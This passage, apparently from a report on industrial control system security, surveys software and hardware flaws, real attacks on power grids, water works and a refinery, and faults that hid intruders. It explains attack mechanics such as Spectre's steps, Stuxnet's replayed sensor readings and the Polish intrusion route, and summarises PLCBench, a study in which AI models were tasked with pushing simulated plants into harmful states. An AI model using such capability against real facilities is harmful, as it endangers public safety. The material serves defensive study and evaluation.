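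Log4j did what its developers had written it to do, but most of its users thought of logging as passive. Many did not know they had the library, because it came inside other products. Siemens and other industrial suppliers had to publish long lists of affected equipment. The developers first turned the exploited feature off by default and then removed it from log messages.

Heartbleed, disclosed in April 2014, also affected a widely used library and a feature that few people had heard of, but its cause was different. The TLS library OpenSSL supported a "heartbeat" message that one computer sends to check that the other is still there. The message contains some data and a statement of its length, and the recipient sends the same data back. OpenSSL did not compare the stated length with the amount of data it had received. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes,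 and receive whatever was next to them in the server's memory.

OpenSSL violated the standard for heartbeat messages, which required recipients to discard a message whose stated length was too large. A tester who sent messages with false lengths could have found Heartbleed by comparing the replies with the standard. The same approach would not have exposed Log4Shell, because Log4j's behaviour matched its documentation.

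Neel Mehta, who had earlier discovered the Apache flaw, was also one of the people who found Heartbleed. Engineers at Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, tried to use Heartbleed to extract a server's private encryption key. They failed and suggested that it might be impossible. But when they set up a vulnerable server and invited the public to try, at least two people obtained the key within a day.

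### Rowhammer

All these attacks relied on the hardware working correctly. Programmers expect a memory cell to keep its value until a program writes a new one. In DRAM, the usual type of main memory, each cell holds a small electric charge that leaks away, so the computer refreshes every row of cells many times a second. Manufacturers had long known that neighbouring rows could disturb each other, but they treated this as a reliability problem.

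In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel found that a program could flip bits in neighbouring rows of memory by reading the same row repeatedly. The reads drained charge from those rows before the next refresh could restore it. The flips occurred in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, in some cases after only 139,000 activations of a row. The effect became known as Rowhammer.

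A year later, Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien, both at Google, used it to take control of a Linux computer. They flipped a bit in a page table, the record that determines which parts of physical memory a program may use. The changed entry gave the program access to one of its own page tables, which it could then edit to give itself access to the rest of memory. The attack was a real but less precise version of the bit flipping that Dullien later assumed in his proof about the two password servers.

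Memory manufacturers added a defence that tracks frequently accessed rows and refreshes their neighbours early. But it can track only a limited number of rows, and researchers overwhelmed it on about 30 per cent of the DDR4 modules they tested by accessing many rows in turn. Denser memory is also easier to disturb. The minimum number of activations needed to flip a bit fell from about 139,000 in DDR3 memory to 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power type.

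Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most neural networks, use a kind of memory that responds more slowly and refreshes more often than ordinary memory. Both differences make an attack harder. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) overcame them in *GPUHammer*, mainly by running many threads that read memory in parallel. On an Nvidia A6000 card, they produced eight bit flips across four banks of memory.

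They then used some of the flips against neural networks that classify images. The attacker finds a vulnerable bit in their own memory, then releases that memory just before the victim's program requests some. The program stores part of its network there, and the attacker hammers the neighbouring rows. Each weight in these networks is a 16-bit number with a five-bit exponent. Changing the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 typically multiplies the weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. The table shows the percentage of images each network classified correctly in the worst of 50 attempts.

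| Network | Before the attack | After a flip in the top exponent bit | After a flip in the fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66 | 0.10 | 56.64 |
| VGG16 | 72.22 | 0.08 | 72.20 |
| ResNet50 | 80.26 | 0.08 | 80.24 |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20 | 0.08 | 77.20 |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92 | 0.04 | 69.84 |

The images belong to 1,000 categories, so random guessing would be right about 0.1 per cent of the time. Flipping one bit among many millions of weights could make each network useless, and eight attempts were usually enough. But the bit's position is critical, as the last column shows. Lin and colleagues tried four flips, of which two hit the top of the exponent and two did almost nothing.

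The attack also requires that the attacker share the GPU with the victim, that the victim use a memory manager that immediately reuses released memory, and that error correction be off, as it is by default on this card. Error correction would correct single flips, but it uses 6.5 per cent of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent. Lin and colleagues found no flips on two other Nvidia models, the A100 and the RTX 3080.

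In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 cards and found graphics memory less resistant than those modest results had suggested. They worked out which rows were physically adjacent, hammered the victim row from both sides, and obtained an average of 129 flips per bank, 64 times as many as before. Nearly all the A6000 cards in their sample were vulnerable. They also flipped a bit in the GPU's page tables, which gave them read and write access to the host computer's main memory.

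Hu and colleagues also left error correction off, and the two teams disagree about how much it would help. Lin and colleagues consider it an effective defence with reasonable overhead. Hu and colleagues point to earlier attacks that defeated it in ordinary memory, but they did not demonstrate such an attack on a graphics card.

### Spectre and Meltdown

Unlike Rowhammer, which makes hardware malfunction, Spectre and Meltdown work on processors that execute every instruction correctly. Jann Horn of Project Zero and several academic teams disclosed them in January 2018.

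Evtyushkin, Benjamin and colleagues (2021) explain in *Computing with Time* that a processor has two layers. The architectural layer, which the processor's manual describes in detail, consists of the registers and memory that instructions can read and change. The layer beneath it consists of parts that exist only to make the processor faster, such as the cache, which keeps copies of recently used data. Manufacturers publish little about how these parts work. Programs cannot read them directly, but they can use timing to infer whether data is in the cache, because cached data arrives sooner.

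A fast processor does not wait when it reaches a condition that it cannot yet evaluate. It guesses the answer and continues, which is called speculative execution. If the guess turns out to be wrong, it discards the results and takes the other path. Designers considered this safe because the discarded work left the registers and memory as they were. It did, however, leave traces in the cache. One version of Spectre uses them as follows:

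1. A program checks that a requested position lies within a table before it reads the table. The attacker makes many valid requests, so the processor learns to guess that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker requests a position far outside the table. The processor guesses wrongly and reads a secret byte from there.
3. Still on the wrong path, it uses the byte to select one of 256 memory locations and loads that location into the cache.
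4. The processor notices the mistake and discards the byte, but the selected location stays in the cache.
5. The attacker measures the access time of all 256 locations. The fastest one reveals the byte.

Meltdown was simpler and affected mainly Intel processors. These processors could fetch data from the operating system's protected memory and briefly work with it before enforcing the rule against reading it. Operating systems now keep most of that memory out of reach while ordinary programs run, and browsers give websites less precise clocks. Both changes have drawbacks, and the first noticeably slowed some programs.

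At first, many people regarded the two attacks as oddities of x86 processors. According to *How Exploits Impact Computer Science Theory*, researchers have since found more than 50 families of such behaviour, which affect all modern processors that handle several instructions at once. Evtyushkin and colleagues built logic gates out of cache and prediction effects. They used the gates to compute SHA-1, a standard cryptographic function, in a layer that ordinary debugging tools do not show.

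Hidden computation is not necessarily dangerous. In *The Page-Fault Weird Machine*, Bangert, Bratus and colleagues made an Intel processor calculate without completing a single instruction, by sending it through an endless series of memory errors. They state that this is neither a vulnerability nor an exploit. An attacker would need to write the tables that control how the processor handles errors, and anyone who can do that normally controls the machine already. Spectre requires less access, but the attacker usually still has to run code on the same processor. That is easy on a shared cloud server or in a browser, but much harder on a PLC that runs only the plant's own program.

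### Whether whole classes of flaw can disappear

A reader could conclude from this history that no system is ever safe. In *Composition Patterns of Hacking*, Bratus, Bangert and colleagues come close to this view when they argue that nobody really understands a program until someone has exploited it. For a water works, that would mean every controller contains dangerous behaviour and its owners can only wait for somebody to find it.

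The cases above cannot support such a strong conclusion, because they are a biased sample. When experts call a flaw harmless and turn out to be right, few people write about it. The Apache and zero-byte cases show that careful people can be wrong, but not how often. Several of the flaws also have the same cause. Fingerd, Apache, Sendmail, the GNU C library and OpenSSL all read or wrote outside the memory they had set aside, which the C language does not prevent.

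Memory-safe languages prevent programs from reading past the end of a table. In Rust, for example, the compiler rejects many unsafe programs, and a program that attempts such a read stops with an error. Google's Android system provides the best evidence that these languages work. Memory errors had been the largest source of Android's vulnerabilities since the first release, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Memory safety*. In 2019, Google began to write more of its new code in memory-safe languages, while leaving most of the old code in place. Memory errors then fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities to 24 per cent by 2024, according to The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%*. The annual number of memory errors also dropped, from 223 to fewer than 50, so their share did not fall merely because other flaws became more common.

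*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory-safety flaws fell below 20 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025. By then Android contained about five million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory vulnerability, fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. The extra safety did not slow developers down. Google withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as comparable C++ changes, and reviewers spent 25 per cent less time on Rust.

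Google was assessing its own programme, and a rate based on one flaw is uncertain. The Rust code is also newer, so researchers have had less time to find its mistakes. But the gap is so wide that these objections hardly affect the main point. Even if researchers found five more such flaws, the rate would be 1.2 per million lines, still more than 800 times lower than the rate for the older code.

Google declared the single Rust flaw unexploitable. It was an overflow in an image library, in one of the sections where programmers can suspend some of Rust's checks. Such sections make up about 4 per cent of Android's Rust code. Android's memory manager, Scudo, surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages that no program may touch, so the overflow would always have crashed the program before it could damage anything. In its first advisory, Apache also predicted that a crash was certain, but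 Cox relied on a side effect of the flaw, whereas Scudo's designers put the guard pages there for this purpose. Google's assurance holds only for devices that use Scudo, and the company is still working with other manufacturers to make it mandatory.

Memory-safe languages do not prevent other kinds of flaw. Log4j was written in Java, which is memory-safe, yet Log4Shell was one of the most serious vulnerabilities of its decade. Writing Bash in Rust would not have stopped it from importing functions. Rowhammer and Spectre exploit hardware, below the level of any programming language. More than 80 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 were not memory-safety flaws.

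Old code also stays in use for a long time. The Apache Software Foundation's current list of flaws includes another stack overflow that a remote client can trigger. It affects versions up to 2.4.68, and the next version came out on 1 October 2026. Android's improvement came mostly from new code in a system that receives regular updates. A water works that keeps a controller for 15 years will benefit mainly when it buys the next one.

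## How attackers reach and disturb physical processes

An attacker who controls a computer in a power grid or water works still has to make the physical process do something harmful, whereas control of the machine is often all that someone breaking into a web server wants. To gain access, attackers must understand the network, including which devices answer from outside, which logins they accept and what they connect to. Causing a physical effect requires different knowledge about the process itself, including which stored value moves which valve and how the protective logic will react.

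*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, and SANS, a security training institute, also distinguishes a successful intrusion from an attack on the control system. In its model, attackers who have broken in still have to develop a way to affect the process, test it and carry it out.

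The official reports on five campaigns between 2015 and 2026 describe attackers getting in by more ordinary means than previously unknown software flaws, even if attackers succeed by knowing a system better than its owners do.

### Ukraine, 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* reports that they struck all three within 30 minutes. Several attackers opened circuit breakers from a distance, using either remote administration tools already on the companies' computers or ordinary control software over a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection into a closed network. The companies believed the attackers had already obtained genuine logins. The US team behind the report interviewed staff but could not examine the technical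 evidence.

E-ISAC and SANS report that employees received emails with Office documents that asked them to enable macros, which are small programs inside a document. Anyone who agreed installed BlackEnergy 3, malware that the attackers appear to have used to record keystrokes and steal the logins. CISA, however, wrote that the role of BlackEnergy remained unknown. E-ISAC and SANS found no exploit code in the incident, and the attackers relied throughout on functions the systems already offered.

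The physical effect took more preparation. The attackers seem to have been inside the networks for over six months. Each company ran a different system for managing its grid, so the attackers had to learn three sets of operator screens. They also wrote malicious firmware (a device's built-in software) for the converters that pass commands to substations. E-ISAC and SANS are highly confident that the attackers tested their methods in advance, probably on their own equipment. Installing the firmware during the attack prevented operators from closing the breakers remotely. The companies switched to manual operation and restored power within several hours.

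In December 2016, malware sent the commands that cut power at a transmission substation outside Kyiv. According to CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis Report*, a US government-sponsored study, the attackers probably entered the network of the grid company Ukrenergo through deceptive emails early that year. On 1 December they began capturing the logins that let them into the control systems.

The malware, known as Industroyer or CrashOverride, could send commands in four industrial protocols. Tripwire's *Industroyer Malware Capable of Causing Significant Harm to Electric Power Systems* quotes the security company ESET as explaining that the protocols' designers, decades earlier, had expected the equipment to be isolated from the outside world. The attackers therefore only had to write software that used the protocols correctly, without looking for flaws in them. Lee's conference presentation *Industroyer/Crashoverride*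 likewise states that the attack did not rely on vulnerabilities.

Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* adds that the malware drew on knowledge of how grids operate and did not depend on any one manufacturer's equipment. It also notes that ESET's report mentions an attack on a Siemens protective relay through a flaw that had been public since 2015. Dragos and ESET sell security services, so they have a commercial reason to make attacks sound sophisticated. Their main finding, however, is that the attackers needed no secret flaw, and CyOTE's account supports it. The US government attributes both Ukrainian attacks to Russian state hackers, according to 2021 updates to CISA's report on the 2015 attack and its *CrashOverride Malware* (2017).

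### Aliquippa and other US water systems, 2023

In November 2023, hackers took over a PLC at a pumping station run by the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The station regulated water pressure for nearby townships. The controller was made by Unitronics, an Israeli company, and its screen began to display an anti-Israel message. Staff switched to manual operation, and the water supply continued.

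A joint advisory from CISA, the FBI and other agencies attributed the campaign to a group linked to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The group compromised at least 75 devices, at least 34 of them in the United States. It searched for controllers that could be reached directly from the internet and still had the manufacturer's default password.

The attackers in Aliquippa controlled the PLC but seem to have done little with it beyond the message. Exposed controllers remained a problem. In April 2026, US agencies warned that Iranian-affiliated hackers had been compromising internet-facing PLCs at water and energy sites since at least March, according to CipherWatch's *Iranian-Affiliated Hackers Target US Water, Energy and Government Facilities via Internet-Exposed PLCs* (2026).

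### Polish energy sites, 2025

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company and a large combined heat and power plant. CERT Polska, the national response team, published its findings in the *Energy Sector Incident Report*.

Every affected wind or solar farm had a device that served as both firewall and VPN gateway. It accepted logins from the internet without a second factor, such as a code from a phone. Behind it, the attackers found substation controllers and other equipment with default passwords. They uploaded corrupted firmware to some devices and deleted system files from others. They also reset the converters that carry commands and changed their network addresses so that nobody could reach them.

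The grid operators lost contact with the sites and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska calculated that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 had stopped. At the large heat and power plant, the attackers had stolen information and privileged logins over several months, but security software blocked their data-destroying malware.

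CERT Polska could not establish how the attackers first got into the gateways, because the attackers had reset the devices, which erased the logs. Some gateways had previously been vulnerable to known flaws that let outsiders run code. Reusing passwords across many sites is also common in the industry, so one stolen login could have given the attackers access to several sites.

The attackers also hit a smaller heat and power plant, which supplies about 50,000 residents. Its staff first blamed contractors who were doing maintenance, and it took CERT Polska more than three months to work out what had happened. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reconstructs the route:

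1. The attackers entered a wind farm through its VPN gateway and logged in to a mobile router there.
2. The router belonged to a private mobile data network, which the regional grid operator used to communicate with equipment at many sites. The network's settings let any device on it contact any other.
3. The attackers scanned this network and found a controller at the heat and power plant. It still had its default password.
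4. That controller was also connected to the plant's internal control network, which the attackers explored for a week.
5. They switched several Siemens PLCs to stop mode and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down.

Operators reset the PLCs and reloaded the control programs from backups, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. CERT Polska knew of no earlier real attack that had reached a plant through a private mobile network. The company that installed the router had changed its default password, but the investigators could not determine whether the attackers obtained the new one or exploited a flaw.

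### The Siemens advisory, 2026

NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), issued with four other US agencies in August, describes attackers who may still be preparing. They use internet scanning services to find Siemens controllers that are exposed or run outdated software, then get in through known vulnerabilities and default or weak logins. Their targets include versions of the S7-1500 that serve as safety controllers.

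The attackers also use AI to write scripts that look like legitimate monitoring tools and can read and change a PLC's memory. The agencies think the purpose is probably to study the sites and prepare for later disruption, and they do not describe any physical damage.

The NSA and its partners say AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to develop such tools, but their advisory includes no measurements to support this. They also warn that owners who give outside contractors remote access to their PLCs may not realise the equipment is exposed.

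### How many attacks needed an unknown flaw

| Campaign | Means of access | Unknown flaw documented? | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Stolen logins | No | About 225,000 customers lost power |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Stolen logins, then protocols designed without security | No | One transmission substation lost power |
| US water systems, 2023 | Default passwords | No | Manual operation in Aliquippa |
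| Poland, 2025 | VPN accounts without a second factor, default passwords | No, but some entry routes remain unclear | Remote control lost at 30 or more sites, one turbine stopped |
| Siemens controllers, 2026 | Known flaws, default or weak logins | No | None reported |

None of the five campaigns is known to have needed an unknown flaw, and all five involved stolen, default or weak logins. This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that attackers depend on secret technical knowledge. The evidence is weaker than it appears, because investigators cannot report a flaw if the attacker has erased the traces, as happened in Poland, and attackers who use unknown flaws may be harder to detect. Stuxnet and Triton, two other well-known attacks on industrial controllers, did use unknown flaws.

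The physical effects were mostly simple too. To open a breaker or stop a PLC, an attacker must find the right device but does not need to predict in detail how the process will behave. In Poland, the attackers could have interfered with electricity generation at the wind and solar farms, but they only disabled equipment. Damaging a machine is harder, and so is holding a process in a dangerous state while its controller acts to correct it.

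### The Aurora generator test

In the Aurora test of March 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory showed that a sequence of breaker commands could wreck a large diesel generator.

A generator that feeds a grid has to turn in step with it. If a breaker disconnects the generator, the engine driving it no longer has a load to work against, so both speed up. Suppose the generator reaches 61 cycles a second while the grid runs at 60. It gains one full cycle every second, so after half a second their cycles are exactly opposite. If the breaker closes at that moment, the grid wrenches the generator back into step, and the shock passes through the shaft into the engine.

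The researchers' program repeatedly opened and closed the breaker at harmful moments. The generator shook, gave off smoke and broke down within minutes. Protective equipment normally disconnects a generator that has fallen out of step, but it waits briefly so that small disturbances don't shut the generator down. The damaging commands fit within that delay.

Opening and closing a breaker are both permitted commands. The harm came from their order and timing. In Paykin and colleagues' terms, the attacker moves the system between two ordinary states at a moment the design does not allow. A monitor that checks each command separately would approve all of them. The researchers staged the test on equipment they controlled, and no publicly known attack has destroyed a generator this way.

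In a more recent laboratory attack that involved no electrical shock, Abbas and Xu (2026), in *MARS*, used a small production line on which a PLC sorts workpieces. One application on the PLC reads a tag on each piece and records whether the piece is valid, while another is only supposed to monitor the result. Abbas and Xu took over the monitoring application and made it write "discard" before the tag reader had finished, so the PLC threw away a valid piece. The attack left the control program unchanged and wrote one of the program's expected values, so a check for out-of-range values would have found nothing.

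### Turning write access into a physical effect

The advisory on Siemens controllers raises the question of how much process knowledge AI can give an attacker who lacks it. In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) connected four commercial PLCs to simulated industrial processes and asked five AI models to cause harm. Each model could run programs and respond to what it observed. They told each model the PLC's network address, the general nature of the process and the harmful state to produce, but not the PLC's protocol, its control program or which stored values affected the process.

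Each run allowed 100 actions and one hour. To succeed, a model had to keep the process in the harmful state for 30 consecutive seconds. Zhou and colleagues judged this from recorded network traffic and simulation data, because a model's account of its success may be wrong. Beforehand, they checked that each process stayed normal for an hour if nobody interfered, and that a script the models never saw could produce the harmful state.

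The models succeeded in 75 of 240 runs, or 31.3 per cent. In 98 runs they failed before reading any valid data from the PLC, usually because they could not find or use its protocol. In 137 runs they changed at least one value that the process depended on, and 75 of those runs, or 55 per cent, led to a sustained effect. The table shows these results by process.

| Simulated process | Runs with a relevant change | Runs with a sustained effect | What the protection logic missed |
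|---|---|---|---|
| One water tank | 34 | 25 | High levels just below the point at which it intervened |
| A heated process | 36 | 20 | High temperatures just below its shutdown point |
| A tank with a heater | 34 | 19 | High level and high temperature together, because it corrected the level but left the heater as it was |
| Four linked tanks | 33 | 11 | An uneven combination of levels, because it responded only when an upper tank was almost full |

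In 137 of the 142 runs in which a model read valid data, it went on to make a relevant change. Models then had more difficulty overcoming a control program that was correcting the disturbance. This was hardest with the four linked tanks, where raising one level also affects others.

To measure how much it helps to see more of the process, Zhou and colleagues repeated 90 of the runs and gave the models extra readings, such as intermediate temperatures and the state of the control loop. Among runs with a relevant change, the success rate rose from 44 to 64 per cent. The models were no better at finding or reading the PLC, so the extra readings helped specifically with the physical part of the attack. This fairly directly supports the idea that understanding a plant's behaviour makes an attacker more effective.

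Individual models varied widely around the average. The best, GPT 5.5, succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, while the other four succeeded in between 5 and 15 each. GPT 5.5 succeeded at least once with each of the 16 combinations of PLC and process, but it succeeded in all three attempts with only 9 of them.

These figures do not measure how likely an AI model is to damage a real plant. A "sustained effect" on the single tank meant keeping it more than 85 per cent full for 30 seconds, which is abnormal but not an overflow. The researchers deliberately left the PLCs open to changes, and no operator was watching. They also chose the harmful states and the protection limits, and used only tasks that their own script could complete. The gaps in the protection logic therefore result partly from the experiment's design, and do not show how common such gaps are in working plants.

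PLCBench starts with an attacker who can already contact the PLC. The UK AI Security Institute has tested the earlier part of an attack on a simulated industrial network. In results published in March 2026, the best models completed on average fewer than two of the seven steps in a complete attack. The newest of those models dated from February, and models improve quickly, so this figure may already be too low. Zhou and colleagues point out that such tests generally measure progress through a network rather than lasting physical effects. Neither experiment shows a model getting all the way from an outside connection to a disturbed process.

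### Do neglected basics matter more?

A sceptic could reasonably conclude that unexplained behaviour is a distraction. The attackers in these campaigns used stolen logins and default passwords, and the remedies have been familiar for decades. In *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*, published after the Polish attacks, CISA and the US energy department advised operators to change default passwords immediately and to require suppliers to enforce such changes in future. A water works with limited money should take its controllers off the internet and change the passwords before paying for a search for weird machines.

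The Polish reports also support this view. The manuals explained the equipment well enough, but security features went unused. Some of the substation controllers could check that new firmware carried a valid digital signature, but the owners had to turn the feature on, and none had. Some protective relays had a default account that would have been disabled automatically if the installers had followed the manufacturer's recommendations.

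Many neglected basics are arguably unexplained behaviour themselves. An owner who does not know that a controller accepts connections from the internet misunderstands what it can do. The private mobile network is the clearest example. The grid operator had rules for how its own systems should communicate with substation equipment, but none for the router's administrative interface. CERT Polska surveyed other organisations with similar networks and found that the setting that let devices contact one another was common in Poland. The setting was a designed function, but the people responsible for the heat and power plant had apparently not foreseen its effect.

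A plant's engineers may know every command that a breaker accepts without having considered the physical effects of sending those commands in quick succession. They may also protect a tank against extreme levels and a heater against extreme temperatures, but overlook a moderately high level combined with a moderately high temperature.

The reply fails if it stretches "unexplained behaviour" to cover every mistake. If an engineer knows that a controller still has its default password and plans to change it next month, the controller's behaviour is explained, and the problem is that nobody has changed the password yet. Public reports rarely include what the owners knew, so we cannot tell how many default passwords were forgotten and how many were knowingly left in place.

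Basic precautions can also stop an attack that nobody foresaw. Changing the password on the one exposed controller at the Polish heat and power plant would probably have blocked the attackers' route, even if no one at the plant had understood the mobile network. But passwords offer little protection once an attacker has a valid login, as in Ukraine in 2015. The damage then depends on which commands the equipment will accept, and in what order.

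## Undiagnosed faults that hide an intruder

When a steam turbine stopped at the Polish heat and power plant, staff first blamed contractors who were working there. This was a sensible guess, since maintenance work surely stops more turbines than hackers do. But the habit of assuming an ordinary cause helps intruders, even those with no special knowledge of the equipment. If pumps regularly trip and readings regularly jump without anyone finding out why, the effects of an intrusion look like one more fault, and staff restart the machine as usual.

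### Stuxnet and the fragile centrifuges

Stuxnet, a worm that antivirus researchers discovered in 2010, attacked Siemens PLCs at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted responsibility. The plant's thousands of IR-1 centrifuges, which spun uranium gas about a thousand times a second, were unreliable, and engineers reportedly replaced up to a tenth of them every year. Damage that occurred gradually over several months could therefore be mistaken for the result of poor manufacturing.

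An early version of the worm closed valves to raise the pressure inside the centrifuges, and a later version changed how fast they spun. According to the security company Symantec, the later version raised the frequency of the motors from about 1,064 hertz to 1,410 for 15 minutes, waited nearly four weeks, lowered it to 2 hertz for 50 minutes, and restored the normal speed. Ralph Langner, a German control-systems specialist who analysed the code, argued that the attackers could have wrecked many centrifuges at once but preferred to wear them out slowly so that the engineers would suspect their own equipment.

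Stuxnet also hid what it was doing. Before it moved the valves, it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and then replayed them in a loop. The replayed readings went to both the operators' screens and the PLC's own control program, so neither the operators nor the program reacted to the rising pressure. Stuxnet also replaced the software library that engineering workstations used to read programs from the PLC, so an engineer who inspected the controller saw the original program without the added code.

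Estimates based on inspectors' counts suggest that Iran removed about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. Nobody outside Iran knows how many of them Stuxnet broke, or what the engineers at Natanz thought was wrong. A small Belarusian antivirus company discovered the worm while investigating why a customer's computer in Iran kept restarting.

### Triton's two shutdowns

In 2017, intruders reached the safety system of Petro Rabigh, a petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. The system consisted of Triconex controllers made by Schneider Electric. Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* summarises a US indictment, which alleges that the intruders entered the company's network in May and studied the safety system's historical logs. They then logged in to an engineering workstation connected to the controllers.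 Some controllers accepted new code only after somebody turned a physical key to "program" mode, but others were already in that mode. In June, the intruders installed an early version of their malware, Triton, on one of these, and within minutes the safety system shut the plant down.

The shutdown happened on a Saturday evening, when few engineers were on site. There are conflicting accounts of the investigation that followed. Julian Gutmanis, who helped respond to the later attack, said in a talk that Schneider examined logs and diagnostics, attributed the shutdown to a mechanical failure, and missed several warning signs (Dark Reading, *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known*, 2019). According to E&E News, an energy news service, Schneider's specialists ran tests at the plant, took the controller to a laboratory and found nothing very unusual. Schneider denies that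 it was on site. It says the owner removed the main processors and sent them to Schneider's laboratory in California. By its account, disconnecting the power had cleared their memory, so Schneider could test only whether they worked, and it returned them after finding that they did.

In all three accounts, nobody recognised an attack and operations resumed. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) confirms that the intruders used Triton in both June and August. If Schneider's version is correct, the laboratory correctly answered only a narrow question, whether the hardware was faulty. But when a controller shuts down a refinery and then passes every test, the shutdown is still unexplained, and the absence of a hardware fault should have made other causes seem more likely.

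The intruders had two more months before the second shutdown, and according to Gutmanis, they ran programs on the network several times in that period. In early August, they installed an updated version of Triton, which spread to other controllers, and the plant shut down again. E&E News reports that the control-room screens showed nothing unusual. FireEye, the security company the owner hired, found that code in the controllers' redundant processors had failed a comparison. According to a passage of its report quoted in CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017), this led to a diagnostic failure message, which a broken processor might also cause.

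This time the shutdown involved six controllers, and engineers looked beyond them. They found unusual traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations. Antivirus software had also flagged a password-stealing tool. The plant stayed down for more than a week.

According to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the malware was meant to let the refinery run unsafely while appearing normal. Gutmanis said the worst outcome could have been a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide. The indictment's allegations are unproven, but the FBI also reports that software bugs in Triton triggered the August shutdown. The attackers evidently did not fully understand the safety system either. According to the indictment, they later broke into a file server to learn how the refinery had responded.

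### Small discrepancies that somebody pursued

In August 1986, the computer centre at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory asked Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had just started work there, to explain a 75-cent discrepancy. The laboratory had two programs for calculating what users owed for computer time, and their monthly totals did not match. Stoll checked the programs and found that they worked. The difference came from an account that somebody had added without a billing address.

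Stoll took most of a year to trace the intruder to Hanover in West Germany, where a group of hackers was selling what it found to the KGB. He connected printers and recorders to the incoming telephone lines and captured every keystroke on equipment the intruder could neither see nor alter. Deleting the accounts and changing the passwords would have been quicker, but he would not have learned who was using the accounts, or that the same person was trying to enter hundreds of other computers.

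In March 2024, Microsoft engineer Andres Freund was measuring the performance of a test version of Debian Linux when he noticed that remote logins used an unexpected amount of processor time and took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the extra half-second to liblzma, a compression library from the XZ Utils project. The library's latest versions contained a backdoor that let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on affected machines.

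A contributor known as Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning enough trust to become a maintainer of the project, and then inserted the backdoor. The backdoor had already caused visible errors in a memory-checking tool. Jia Tan offered an innocent explanation and helped packagers of another Linux system make the errors go away. The attacker was also the person others asked to diagnose the fault. Freund published his findings on 29 March, before the affected versions reached the stable releases of the major Linux systems.

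People remember these two cases because they led to discoveries, so they don't show that every discrepancy deserves this much attention. Nobody counts the engineers who spent a week on a slow login and found a badly configured server. Freund said that his discovery had depended on many coincidences. Both men also had advantages that plant operators usually lack. They knew precisely what to expect, since accounts should balance to the cent, and they could repeat the measurement without stopping a process. They could also inspect the software, whereas a water works often cannot inspect the software in its controllers.

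### Blackouts without an attacker

People can also suspect an attack where there was none. On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada. It started in Ohio, where the alarm software in the control room of the electricity company FirstEnergy stopped working at 14:14. The screens did not show the failure, so the operators assumed that no alarms meant no problems. Shortly afterwards, a neighbouring company called about a power line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm for it. Over the next hour and a half, three important lines sagged into trees and shut off. The operators were in much the same position as those at Natanz, although nobody was deceiving them.

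A worm called Blaster had begun to spread three days earlier and was an obvious suspect. The joint US-Canadian investigation found no evidence that Blaster or any deliberate attack had caused the blackout. The alarm software had failed because of a race condition, a bug whose effect depends on the exact timing of events. Two processes had gained permission to change the same data at the same moment, which corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. Engineers from the manufacturer, General Electric, and its consultants took weeks to find the bug, which they could reproduce only by slowing down parts of the software. The bug could occur only within a window of milliseconds, and the product had run for a combined three million hours without anyone seeing it.

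Abshari and Sridhar (2025), in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, cite this blackout in criticising research on unusual behaviour in plants for concentrating on attacks and neglecting ordinary failures. An attacker who knew about the bug might have found it useful for silencing alarms, but would have needed a way to trigger it at the right moment.

On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power. The next day, the Spanish grid operator said it had found no sign of an intrusion, while a judge at Spain's National Court opened an inquiry into possible computer sabotage. The Spanish government reported in June that it had found no evidence of a cyberattack.

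A complete technical explanation took much longer. The European association of grid operators set up a panel of 49 experts, according to Modern Power Systems, led by experts from two grid companies that the blackout had not affected. The panel's factual report, which ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* dates to 3 October 2025, established the order of events. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* noted that the causes had still not been stated. The final report gave them on 20 March 2026, almost 11 months after the blackout.

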